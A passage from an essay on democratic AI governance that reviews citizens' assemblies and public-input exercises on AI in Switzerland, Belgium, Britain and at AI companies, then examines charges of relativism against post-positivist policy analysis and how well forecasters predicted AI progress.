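Landemore and Tang's argument depends on the payoff of 3 for racing alone in the table. If that payoff were 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and assurance would not help. They think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to ruin anyone, or that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, would assign racing alone a higher payoff. Whether the race is a stag hunt is therefore part of the dispute about AI risk.

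Lay people are also probably not the best witnesses. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet officers inspected each other's sites, and each government trusted its own inspectors. Members of an assembly could not check a company's training runs themselves and would have to rely on evaluators. They could still say what pace of AI development would be too fast, which inspectors cannot do. Rivals might find it easier to accept a pace chosen by people from many countries than one proposed in Washington or Beijing.

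### The mandate objection

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, thinks that selection by lot and careful deliberation can help people find common ground on "a clear political mandate". The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that an assembly cannot have such a mandate. Voters do not choose an assembly's members and cannot remove them as they can legislators.

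Defenders of randomly selected citizen panels reply that a panel will conclude what everybody would have concluded with the same time and evidence. Lafont answers that members change their minds as they learn, so by the final vote their views no longer match those of the public, who have heard none of the evidence. Expecting the public to accept the verdict therefore means asking them to defer blindly. Juries also bind people who did not choose them, but a jury decides one case at a time under laws that elected legislators made.

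Irish referendums offer a test of how well a citizens' assembly represents the wider public. In 2017, 64% of the members voting in Ireland's Citizens' Assembly supported abortion without restriction as to reason, with various time limits. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. A later assembly recommended replacing the constitution's clause on women's duties in the home, and in 2024 voters rejected the government's amendment by 74% to 26%. The government had weakened the assembly's wording, so the result does not show that voters rejected the assembly's own proposal. In both cases, voters made the final decision, so the public did not have to defer to an assembly of about a hundred people.

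Lafont does not object to assemblies that advise, challenge officials or start a wider debate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* goes further, criticising research on AI and democracy for concentrating on selection by lot and deliberation at the expense of the lasting publics on which democracy depends. In the loss-of-control example, the legislature can answer much of the objection by enacting the limit itself, because voters can then punish the people who adopted it. It would be wise to let a later legislature change the limit too.

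Without an assembly, the decision may fall to people who also have no mandate. Austin quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers, and points out that nobody elected him to make that choice. OpenAI itself says in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* (2026) that democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. Legislators therefore have good reason to listen to an assembly while they have set no limits of their own, but this does not give the assembly a right to bind anyone.

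Lafont's objection is hardest to answer for a global assembly, because no world legislature or referendum could adopt its conclusions. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), accepts that the result would not bind governments as a treaty does. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments invoke against one another. People outside the assembly would not have to defer to such an agreement, so the objection would be much weaker. But the agreement would also give rivals less assurance. Landemore suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and supplies of AI chips. Governments would have to impose that penalty, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would first consider what the governments that control the chips were likely to do.

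## What public deliberation on AI has produced

Several groups of citizens have deliberated about AI, though with less official backing than the hypothetical assembly that set a limit on loss of control. In the best documented cases, no government or company promised in advance to follow the participants' recommendations. The results can still show whether ordinary people raise value judgments that experts overlook, and whether anyone in power acts on them.

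### A survey and an assembly in Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne. Its AI centre organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with a private foundation. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. The organisers asked everyone at these addresses to complete a questionnaire and say whether they would attend. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 volunteered, and the organisers chose the participants from these by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political views. Volunteers were more likely than respondents as a whole to have a degree, and less likely to be on the political right. The lottery narrowed the political gap and reversed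 the education gap, with 37.5% of the final group having a degree, against 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers.

The same organisers ran the survey and the four-day discussion, so readers can compare people's survey answers with what a smaller group proposed after deliberating. The survey's figures on priorities come from the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* and from the full report.

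| Subject | Survey (734 people) | Assembly (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 59% very or extremely concerned, but only 9% of all choices of policy priority | One of five main issues, with a proposed levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
| Uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 40% made preventing it one of their priorities | No proposal specifically about it |
| Telling people from machines | 90% want AI systems to identify themselves | A label for work made by humans |
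| Contact between people | No question | More public money for sports clubs, theatre and scouts |
| Who should govern AI | 31% said the Swiss government, 27% did not know | A new federal office for AI |

Some of these differences come from the format. Respondents could pick at most two priorities, and 68% chose data protection, which left less room for jobs. The assembly could keep five issues, and jobs was one of them.

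More surprisingly, the assembly did little about uncontrolled AI. The members' preamble asks for limits on how far AI systems may decide for themselves, but none of the 20 proposals includes a measure to set them. The choice of material may be the reason. The opening talk covered the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects, and its published outline does not mention loss of control. A legislator who relied on the proposals alone would underestimate a worry that 63% of respondents felt strongly.

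The assembly went further than the survey by describing the kind of life AI policy should protect. Its members did not want AI in every area of life. They thought everyone should remain free to do without it, and that the state should pay to keep people meeting in person. An analyst could add loneliness to a risk model once somebody had identified it as a harm. The wish to remain free not to use AI is harder to include, because it is a claim about what people are entitled to and has no probability. But the organisers did not ask experts the same questions, so the assembly's results do not establish that experts had overlooked these points.

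The EPFL AI Center calls the assembly's results a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political debate. No public authority had commissioned the assembly, so none was obliged to respond to it.

### The Belgian panel and the AI Act

Belgium's foreign ministry organised a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while Belgium chaired the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate laws. The Belgian Presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes how the organisers posted 16,200 letters, received 1,170 acceptances and drew 60 members by lot. They sent half of the letters to poorer people, who are less inclined to join such panels, and reserved a third of the places for young people. Members received €320 for three weekends, and only three dropped out.

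The ministry asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European institutions and companies should focus on over the next five years. Members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, chose their own sub-themes and questioned speakers. They approved nine messages almost unanimously. Much of the content was uncontroversial, such as training for workers and teachers, more European research, and human oversight. Bolder ideas included a tax on profits from AI, financial penalties for suppliers of useless applications, and a universal basic income as a possible response to lost jobs.

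The members disagreed most clearly with the EU's legislators over deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. The AI Act mainly requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. The members were surprised to learn that the Act treated deepfakes as a low risk, and wanted them in the high-risk class. They argued that deepfakes make people doubt reliable information as well as false information. This argument is partly a factual claim about how people react and partly a judgment that damage spread thinly over the whole public can be as serious as damage to one person, such as a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects.

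The panel could not have changed the Act, because the EU institutions had agreed on it on 9 December 2023, a month before the ministry posted the invitations. In its press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU), the ministry acknowledged "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act. At the end of the final weekend, an official guaranteed that the ministry would pass the panel's work on to politicians, but nobody committed to acting on it.

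Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, call this "citizenwashing", meaning that an authority appears to involve the public but does not seriously consider using what people say. The two researchers, who attended all three weekends, object that the ministry's questions assumed AI development would go ahead, so members had no occasion to ask whether it should. Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, and critics from trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. When a member said that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI, a moderator interrupted and called on someone else.

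Petit and Oleart also report that the organisers changed their choice of speakers for the last weekend because members had been so critical of AI at first. Members' average trust in AI, measured by the same questionnaire at the start and the end, rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5. The organisers took this as evidence that panels transform attitudes, but the rise could reflect better information, friendlier speakers or both, and the questionnaire results do not show which.

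Petit and Oleart overstate their case when they write that the panel's messages are largely in line with EU policy and neglect social and environmental effects. The members warned that AI monopolies could endanger democracy, devoted one of the nine messages to the environment, and rejected the Act's treatment of deepfakes. The panel's timing and influence support the criticism that it was decorative much better than the content of its messages does.

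### Accuracy or explanation

An older and narrower British exercise produced the clearest finding about values. Many of the most accurate AI systems reach their answers in ways nobody can fully explain, so regulators had to ask how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. In 2019, researchers in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, put the question to two citizens' juries of 18 people each. The jurors compared three AI systems, ranging from a very accurate one that gave no explanations to a less accurate one that gave full explanations, in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders should be offered rehabilitation.

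*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reported that jurors preferred accuracy in two medical settings but valued explanations as much as accuracy or more in two others. The jurors said that a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and that explanations help people notice when a system is biased. In medicine, they gave more weight to what a wrong decision would do to the patient. The researchers concluded that the public may care less about explanations in healthcare than professionals often assume. Experts had considered the value of explanations, but may have misjudged how much it mattered to the people they wanted to protect.

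Researchers can learn some of this more cheaply from a survey. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants moved a slider between accuracy and explainability for five uses of AI. They liked explanations but put accuracy first when they had to choose, especially when the stakes were high. The juries also gave reasons, which a regulator needs when deciding about a setting that nobody was asked about. For example, a school that uses AI to place pupils in classes looks more like the job applicant's case than the stroke patient's, because a pupil can learn from an explanation.

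In 2020 the regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drew on the juries when they published guidance on explaining AI decisions. They advised organisations to fit the explanation to the setting. The guidance is not legally binding, but the regulator used the juries' views on a question it needed to answer.

### Public input to AI companies

Companies make many of the important decisions about AI, and some have asked the public for advice. In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,000 Americans which AI risks mattered most. The group matched the US population in age, sex, income and region. Participants chose between pairs of statements about what it would take to keep the public safe from AI, and could add statements of their own. The final pool had 136 statements,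 92 of them written by the organisers.

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants wrote all five of the top statements. The highest-ranked was about the danger of relying too much on systems that people do not understand. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance came first, misuse came fourth, and dangers from advanced AI, such as a takeover, came sixth. Statements against regulation came last.

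The organisers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk, but the data support this only weakly. The categories for oversight and understanding contained only five statements each, so one popular statement could raise a category's average a lot. People choosing between "sufficient regulations" and protection against one particular harm also have a reason to prefer the regulations, which could cover many harms.

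Participants ranked the statements alone, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to an assembly. Six of them later discussed the results with OpenAI. One feared that chatbots would weaken critical thinking as satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their own way. OpenAI had already described overreliance in its safety documentation for GPT-4, but it learned from the exercise where people ranked that danger. The organisers had hoped for a list of risks that researchers could build tests for, but participants gave priority to who would oversee the companies.

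OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant taking part in the discussion, considering the report and responding to it. In its reply, OpenAI accepted that overreliance needed better evaluation and listed its existing programmes, but it made no specific commitment to any of the six recommendations.

Anthropic went a little further the same year. Siu (2025) notes in *Let the Public Govern AI* that the company and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a "constitution", a list of principles for an AI model to follow. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from this research to its own constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights. The change is small, but it is the best evidence that public input can supply a value a developer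 had left out. Anthropic was under no obligation to make it.

### What sponsors ask and what they gain

A sponsor who chooses the question can rule out some answers. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the event with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), one of the guiding questions was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" This presupposes that users see value in agents, so someone who would rather not deal with them at all could say so, but would not be answering the question. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that it and Meta held another forum the same month on AI wearables such as smart glasses, a type of product that Meta sells.

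The Stanford lab has also used questions that no company wrote. In October 2025, it invited 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares their opinions with those of control groups, to show whether the event or something in the news had shifted them. Siu, the lab's associate director, defends the company forums as giving firms insights that their own staff would miss, but concedes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough".

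Organisers can also restrict the answers. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it considered impossible to act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". OpenAI could have acted on that by stopping, so the statement was impossible to act on only if the company's existence was not up for discussion. The rule was published, so readers can see what it excluded.

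On 26 March 2026, the University of Edinburgh held the Data and AI Exchange, a one-day event with 99 participants. The university's announcement, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, calls it a "stakeholder assembly" of people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, and reserves the term "citizens' assembly" for a group chosen at random. Neither the announcement nor the full report, Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026), explains how the university found or selected the participants, so their agreement cannot show what people in Scotland generally think.

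Experts opened each of three sessions, which covered infrastructure, uses of AI, and ethics. Thirteen tables then discussed different prompts, and each wrote three proposed actions on cards. Facilitators grouped the cards on a wall to see where the tables agreed. Several tables independently asked for a standing citizens' assembly on AI. In the discussion of health data, participants proposed that commercial access should have to benefit society and science as well as the company, though some doubted that companies should have access at all. Many of the people in the room were experts, so the event doesn't show that experts had missed these value judgments.

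The university wrote the 16 recommendations itself and acknowledges they are not a verbatim record. One would make the university the standing assembly's partner, and another would give long-term funding to the national supercomputer the university hosts. The wording may also have become weaker between the cards and the report. The announcement describes a call for a "statutory" public benefit requirement for private access to health data, while the report recommends "improved mechanisms and guidance". Neither the Scottish nor the UK government had agreed to follow the recommendations.

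In Switzerland, one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and gives EPFL as an example. The co-director of EPFL's AI centre had given the opening talk. The members may well have reached this view without prompting, since 57% of respondents to the survey beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who have learned much of what they know about AI from their host are badly placed to notice what the host left out.

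### Vague recommendations

Petit and Oleart complain that the Belgian messages were too abstract to serve any definite policy goal. The organisers had deliberately asked for a "vision" rather than recommendations because they feared that technical details would soon be out of date. The Swiss members were more specific, but they asked for a law and an audit body to check "ethical compliance" without saying what an ethical company must do. A government can welcome such a proposal without changing anything, and nobody can later establish whether it did what it promised.

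Narrow questions produce more definite answers. The British jurors chose between three systems in four settings, and a regulator could use the result. But the organisers wrote the scenarios so that accuracy conflicted with explanation, and a simple, explainable system sometimes performs just as well. A sponsor who narrows the question to avoid vague answers therefore gains more control over what people can say.

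Organisers could split the work to reduce both problems. One group of citizens would choose the questions, experts would work out several options for each, and another group would choose between the options. For example, after the Belgian panel prioritised deepfakes, a later panel could have compared a duty to label them, the stricter rules for high-risk systems, and a ban on certain kinds of deepfake, using estimates of what each would cost and prevent. This would have taken longer, but it would have given legislators a position they had to accept or reject.

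### Keeping track of public input

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, point out that European and German law does not require public input into the management of AI risks. They surveyed 488 Germans about AI that gives legal advice or settles legal disputes, and found that people could name many specific risks and benefits and weigh them against each other. On this evidence, public input is missing because the law does not require it, rather than because people have nothing useful to say.

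In 2023, the People's Panel on AI met in England during the UK government's AI Safety Summit, and its members spent a week attending fringe events and following updates from the summit. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. Connected by Data, which organised the panel, is now the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance. The campaign is aimed at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other groups.

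The campaign launched a white paper around the Geneva meetings of July 2026 and published practical recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of the month. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. Its supporters include Missions Publiques, the consultancy that organised the Belgian panel, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The campaign has not yet produced a deliberation whose findings anyone could assess. Governments will decide whether citizens get a formal place in the Dialogue.

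Even with a formal place, participants would need a way to learn what became of their advice. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger", a record that software can read and outsiders can audit. It links each contribution from the public to the change it caused in an AI system and to a test that shows the change.

Suppose that residents use an image generator to discuss the design of a park, and notice that its pictures leave out paths for wheelchairs. The ledger would work like this:

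1. The organisers record the residents' complaint, the terms on which they agreed to take part, and how much they were paid.
2. The developers correct the fault and link the correction to the complaint.
3. They add a repeatable test, consisting of a set of requests and a guide for scoring the pictures, and run it on every later version.
4. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher", which asks the operator to pause the function until it works again.
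5. If the residents' test catches the failure, they earn credits, which the organisation can convert into payment.

Mushkani checked the public documents of four projects in which residents helped shape AI tools for city planning. None fully documented how contributions led to particular changes, and only one clearly reported how it paid participants. These projects took participation seriously, so the gaps are probably wider elsewhere. Mushkani has shown that the record format works on sample entries, but has not yet tested a ledger in a live public project.

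Mushkani acknowledges limits to the proposal. A voucher has force only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it, for instance in a purchasing contract. An organisation might fill in every field of the ledger just for appearances. A detailed record could also expose participants who criticise powerful bodies, and credits could tempt people to submit poor contributions in bulk.

The tracing part could be useful well beyond software. In Edinburgh, a ledger would have shown who replaced the "statutory" requirement with "guidance", and why. In Belgium, the organisers would have had to note beside the request on deepfakes that legislators had already settled the matter, and might then have told the members at the start. For this to work, organisers would also have to record the contributions they reject, such as the statement that people should not be dabbling in AI.

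## The charge of relativism

Keeping track of advice shows who influenced a policy, but not whether the advice was good. Critics suspect that post-positivists have no way to judge its quality. These critics argue that analysts who admit that values influence findings must also accept relativism, the view that no claim is better justified than another except relative to some group's standpoint.

The charge of relativism can mean three things. Some critics think post-positivists deny that there are facts. Others accept that post-positivists believe in facts but think they have no standard for ranking arguments. Since 2016, critics have also blamed post-positivists for giving an excuse to "post-truth" politicians, who treat inconvenient facts as one side's opinion. Each accusation needs its own answer, because someone who believes in facts may still have no way to rank arguments about them,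 and dishonest people can exploit a sound theory.

### What Fischer wrote about facts

Fischer's 1998 essay gives some basis for the claim that post-positivists deny facts. He wrote that "there can be no such thing as a 'fact'" as people conventionally use the term, and he called scientific claims the "relative product of a community of practitioners". He also wrote that groups that reason differently can make valid judgments about the same phenomena, and that the most powerful have largely decided whose reasoning prevails. A reader could fairly conclude that a fact is whatever the strongest group agrees on.

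But Fischer accepted that real objects exist, and he argued that looking at a problem from more perspectives "need not lead to a hopeless relativism", because the world prompts and constrains interpretations even though it rarely leaves only one. For example, Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. One reader may find that alarming and another may find it reassuring because the network had no defenders, but both have to accept that the attack succeeded three times.

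Fischer also rejected the correspondence theory of truth, on which a statement is true if it matches the facts. He preferred a coherence theory, which judges a statement by how well it fits with experience as a whole. The usual objection is that a good conspiracy theory is coherent too. Fischer can reply that experience includes measurements, so a theory that ignores them does not fit. The reply works, but it means that a community cannot simply decide what the facts are, only how to describe them and when the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim. The charge of relativism therefore applies to some of Fischer's sentences but not to the position he defends.

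He is less clear about how to rank arguments. He relies on researchers' shared practical judgment, which he thinks can expose "the incompetent charlatan". That works if the researchers include capable critics. But astrologers also share a practical judgment, so agreement within a community cannot be the only standard.

### Lynn's reply

Laurence Lynn (1999), in *A place at the table*, called the critique by Fischer and his allies "a decontextualized caricature, virtually a parody" of how analysts train and work. He argued that analysts rely on intuition, argument and ethical concerns, deal constantly with politics, and often speak for interests that would otherwise have no voice. According to *Q‐method and the isms* (1999), a comment on the same debate, he particularly disputed the claim that positivism threatens democracy by empowering experts. Lynn added that analysts had once worked mainly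 in federal agencies, which had a monopoly on the relevant numbers, but had since spread throughout the political system, where rivals are now more likely to counter an official's figures with their own.

Lynn accepted that some tools the critics liked could be useful, including Q-methodology, in which people sort statements by how much they agree with them and the researcher uses statistics to find groups who sort them alike. Applied to the police face recognition threshold, it might reveal a group of officers who share the worries of wrongly matched residents. Durning (1999), in *The transition from traditional to postpositivist policy analysis*, also saw a role for the technique. He described a gap between theorists and practitioners, and doubted that the theory would revolutionize practice.

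In *Social Science and Its Critics* (2025), the political theorist Adrian Blau renews Lynn's complaint. He asks why many post-positivists wrongly say that social scientists avoid values, attack the search for laws even though it often no longer matters, and say little about scientific methodology.

The AI risk cases partly support Lynn and Blau. SaferAI's researchers published their doubtful assumptions and warned people not to base decisions on the exact numbers, which Fischer's positivist would not do. But Fischer also complained that doctoral students learned statistical methods with little training in the value judgments behind them, and a survey of syllabuses would test that better than either side's examples. Lynn's reply also involves a concession, because if analysts already use ethical arguments, other people have good reason to want those arguments in the open, where they can criticise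 them.

### Did post-positivists help to cause post-truth politics?

In 2016, Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year, defining it as a term for circumstances in which objective facts influence public opinion less than appeals to emotion and personal belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett blamed postmodernists for making cynicism about truth respectable. *Experts and the Will of the People* (2020), by the sociologists Harry Collins, Robert Evans and colleagues, makes the milder claim that scholars who study science as a social activity "unwittingly" support populism by making scientific expertise seem less important.

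Constructivist theory seems unlikely to have influenced right-wing denial directly. Hartley, in *Owning the libs*, calls the connection "incidental rather than causal", since few politicians are likely to have read the theorists. *No funeral bells* (Jasanoff and Simmet, 2017) traces disputes over official facts to an older cause, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which Congress passed partly because businesses feared that federal agencies' monopoly on information would hurt them. The Act let courts review the agencies' decisions, and groups across the political spectrum then used it for decades to dispute official facts. Jasanoff and Simmet also doubt that people have stopped caring about expertise, citing a 2016 poll in which 85% of Britons wanted politicians to consult experts on difficult decisions. This evidence counts less against Collins and Evans, who need to show only that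 scholars weakened experts' standing among educated people who might otherwise have defended them.

Fischer defends his approach by arguing that it helps to explain post-truth politics. Fischer (2019), in *Knowledge politics and post-truth in climate denial*, distinguishes social constructivism, a theory of how people produce what they accept as knowledge, from postmodernism, which he thinks some followers took too far. He uses social constructivism to analyse a 2011 conference of climate change deniers that the journalist Naomi Klein attended. The speakers talked less about temperatures than about taxes, regulation and the redistribution of wealth. Fischer concludes that they rejected the data because they distrusted the people who produced it and feared the policies that might follow, so checking facts will not be enough to persuade them. This does not endorse their view, just as a historian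 can explain why people believed in witches without sharing the belief.

An experiment published in 2014 by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay supports the explanation. They gave people the same scientific statement about rising temperatures with one of two proposed remedies. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said when the remedy was government regulation, and 55% did when it was free-market innovation. This is one experiment in one country, but it tested Fischer's claim more directly than quotations from a conference can.

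Fischer also observes that climate deniers do not usually argue like constructivists. They rely on a crude version of positivism, citing Popper and demanding that scientists prove the human contribution to warming, though Popper himself would have rejected that demand. A constructivist can answer that scientists never have final proof and that the best knowledge available is the consensus of qualified researchers, about 97% of whom accept a major human role.

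Critics have stronger grounds for objecting to other passages. Fischer writes of climate deniers that the logic of practical reason "entitles them to their position", but they hold two positions. One is that climate policy threatens economic freedom, which is partly a value judgment and may be reasonable. The other is that people are not warming the climate much, and valuing free markets is no reason to believe that. Fischer also calls the destruction of the free market the deniers' "alternative fact", although it is a prediction that could turn out wrong. And he seems to treat the 3% of scientists who dissent as a 3% uncertainty in the numbers, but the share of dissenters is not the probability that the majority is mistaken.

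Two years later, in *Truth and Post-Truth in Public Policy*, Fischer extended the argument to Covid-19 denial and found similar worries about personal freedom and the economy. He disagrees with policy scholars who think better evidence is the remedy, because evidence has to mean something to the people who receive it. Hartley doubts that this argument applies to every denier. Some have a political aim, but he thinks others want only to baffle and humiliate their opponents, and an analyst who looks for their underlying concern will attribute to them one they don't have. Campbell and Kay's result suggests that many ordinary voters do have such a concern, whatever the motives of the loudest politicians.

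### Bacchi on experts and populism

Carol Bacchi's method is to ask what a proposal represents the problem to be. In *The attack on DEI* (2026), she admits to "momentary disquiet" at the apparent parallels between her followers' criticism of diversity policies and the Trump administration's orders to end them. She examines five articles that apply her method to inclusion policies. All five call for the policies to go further, and several question the idea of formal equality on which the orders rest. She therefore concludes that the method weakens the attack.

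In a post of 29 October, *Have people had enough of experts?*, she answers a similar worry about populism. Her example is a study that criticises expert-dominated mental health care in Chile. She argues that it would count as populist only under a definition that treats any contrast between experts and communities as one between a corrupt elite and a pure people. She suggests perhaps using "science" in the plural.

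The five articles show how sympathetic scholars have used the method, but not what other uses it allows. An opponent of diversity policies could apply the same questions just as competently, asking what those policies leave unexamined, such as the claims of applicants who lose out. Deciding between the two analyses would take evidence about how employers hire and an argument about what equality requires. Bacchi's questions are useful for finding assumptions, but they provide no way to rank the answers. The complaint that post-positivists lack a standard is therefore fairer when made against her method than against Fischer's essay.

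### From "values matter" to "anything goes"

Relativists and their critics often both assume that if value choices shape findings, no finding can be better than another. Critics of expert-run risk assessment have good reasons to think that value choices shape findings, but it does not follow that all findings are equally good.

Suppose pathologists examine slides from 50 rats that ate dioxin and 50 that did not. The figures are invented.

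| | Clear tumours | Borderline slides | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats fed dioxin | 12 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Other rats | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A pathologist who worries most about missing a danger may count 18 tumours in the rats fed dioxin, while one who worries most about false alarms may count 12. Their values affect the count, but neither could defend a count of 30. The rats fed dioxin also have more tumours than the other group under every choice, even if someone counts strictly in the dioxin group and generously in the other (12 against 5). Several answers are therefore defensible, but they are a small part of the possible answers.

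If one claim can be better justified than another only relative to a group's standpoint, the same is true of relativism, and people with other standpoints can ignore it. Fischer cannot accept this view, because he cites historical and sociological studies to show that scientists do not work as positivists think, and he must believe those studies are better evidence than the textbooks he criticises.

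Three standards can rank arguments without assuming that anybody is free of values. First, people should be consistent, applying the same rules to themselves as to their opponents and not relying on a claim in one place while denying it in another. This test can only rule arguments out, since a false argument may also be consistent. Second, the argument must fit the evidence, including evidence its supporters did not choose. Third, it should survive the objections of capable people who want it to fail.

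Climate science shows how the last standard works. In 2009, someone published hacked emails in which researchers at the University of East Anglia discussed how to present their results, including awkward ones. An independent review led by Muir Russell concluded in 2010 that the researchers' honesty was not in doubt but criticised their lack of openness. Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted the temperature records, gave the best reply to the remaining suspicion when he and his colleagues reanalysed the records and found much the same warming. Their analysis showed that the result held without anyone having to decide whether the original researchers had political motives.

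Sometimes more than one argument meets the standards. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores, the demand for equal false-positive rates and the demand for scores that mean the same for everyone were both consistent, and both fitted the data. A post-positivist has to admit that analysis gives no grounds for choosing between them. This is a much narrower claim than relativism, because the same analysis refutes the claim that the software had both properties.

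### Testing the standards on AI forecasts

In *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy* (2025), Stadelmann, who directs an AI centre at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, complained that people base their arguments about AI on what they want or fear it to be. He assessed ten commonly cited risks, treating AI as basically a normal technology. He found no plausible scientific path to artificial general intelligence and argued that existential risk is purely hypothetical and therefore "must not drive current policy". He expected the effect on jobs to be manageable, saw dependence on AI as a major risk, and recommended education, regulation of AI companies' business models, and public funding for "prohuman" AI.

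Stadelmann is right to ask for evidence, but he does not apply that standard consistently. He offers his view of jobs as an assumption, and predicts without evidence that people will cope with fake content by trusting smaller, more personal circles. He treats bias in algorithms as well understood and mainly a matter of implementation, although no implementation could have satisfied both sides in the COMPAS dispute. He also wants governments to monitor evidence on long-term risks but leave those risks out of policy while they seem hypothetical, even though funding the monitoring is itself a policy.

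Events have since tested some of his expectations. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 24 October 2026) compares forecasts by several groups, and Todd's own, with what happened over 18 months.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
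| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

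Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who had expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd traces part of his error to arithmetic. If a score doubles at a steady pace, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first step and expects another two-point gain from 10% will predict 12% and be badly wrong. People of any political outlook can recognise that mistake.

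A single surprise does not discredit a forecaster. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027, and events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14. Forecasting researchers therefore use measures such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Todd's forecast scores (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Researchers can rank forecasters by their average scores over many questions without judging their worldviews.

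Todd's headline needs some qualification, because he chose which forecasts to review and shorter-term ones did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for 2025, against an actual 40.7%. The median was too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 on the Cybench hacking exercises. The claim that "almost everyone" was too slow therefore applies mainly to forecasts made more than a year ahead.

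These results weaken the case for Stadelmann's confidence about the path of AI, though they do not prove that general intelligence is near. His assumption about jobs has held up so far. The results also count against his way of discounting forecasts. He attributed the attention given to predictions of powerful AI to their supporters' visibility and economic power. The company leaders did have a financial interest in high expectations, which is a good reason to check their claims but not evidence that the claims are false. Their forecasts still came closest to the results.

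These scores, like the mathematics results that changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind, show what AI can do but provide hardly any evidence of whether it is dangerous. Forecasts of catastrophe still depend mostly on the quality of the arguments.

### Does discussion improve factual judgment?

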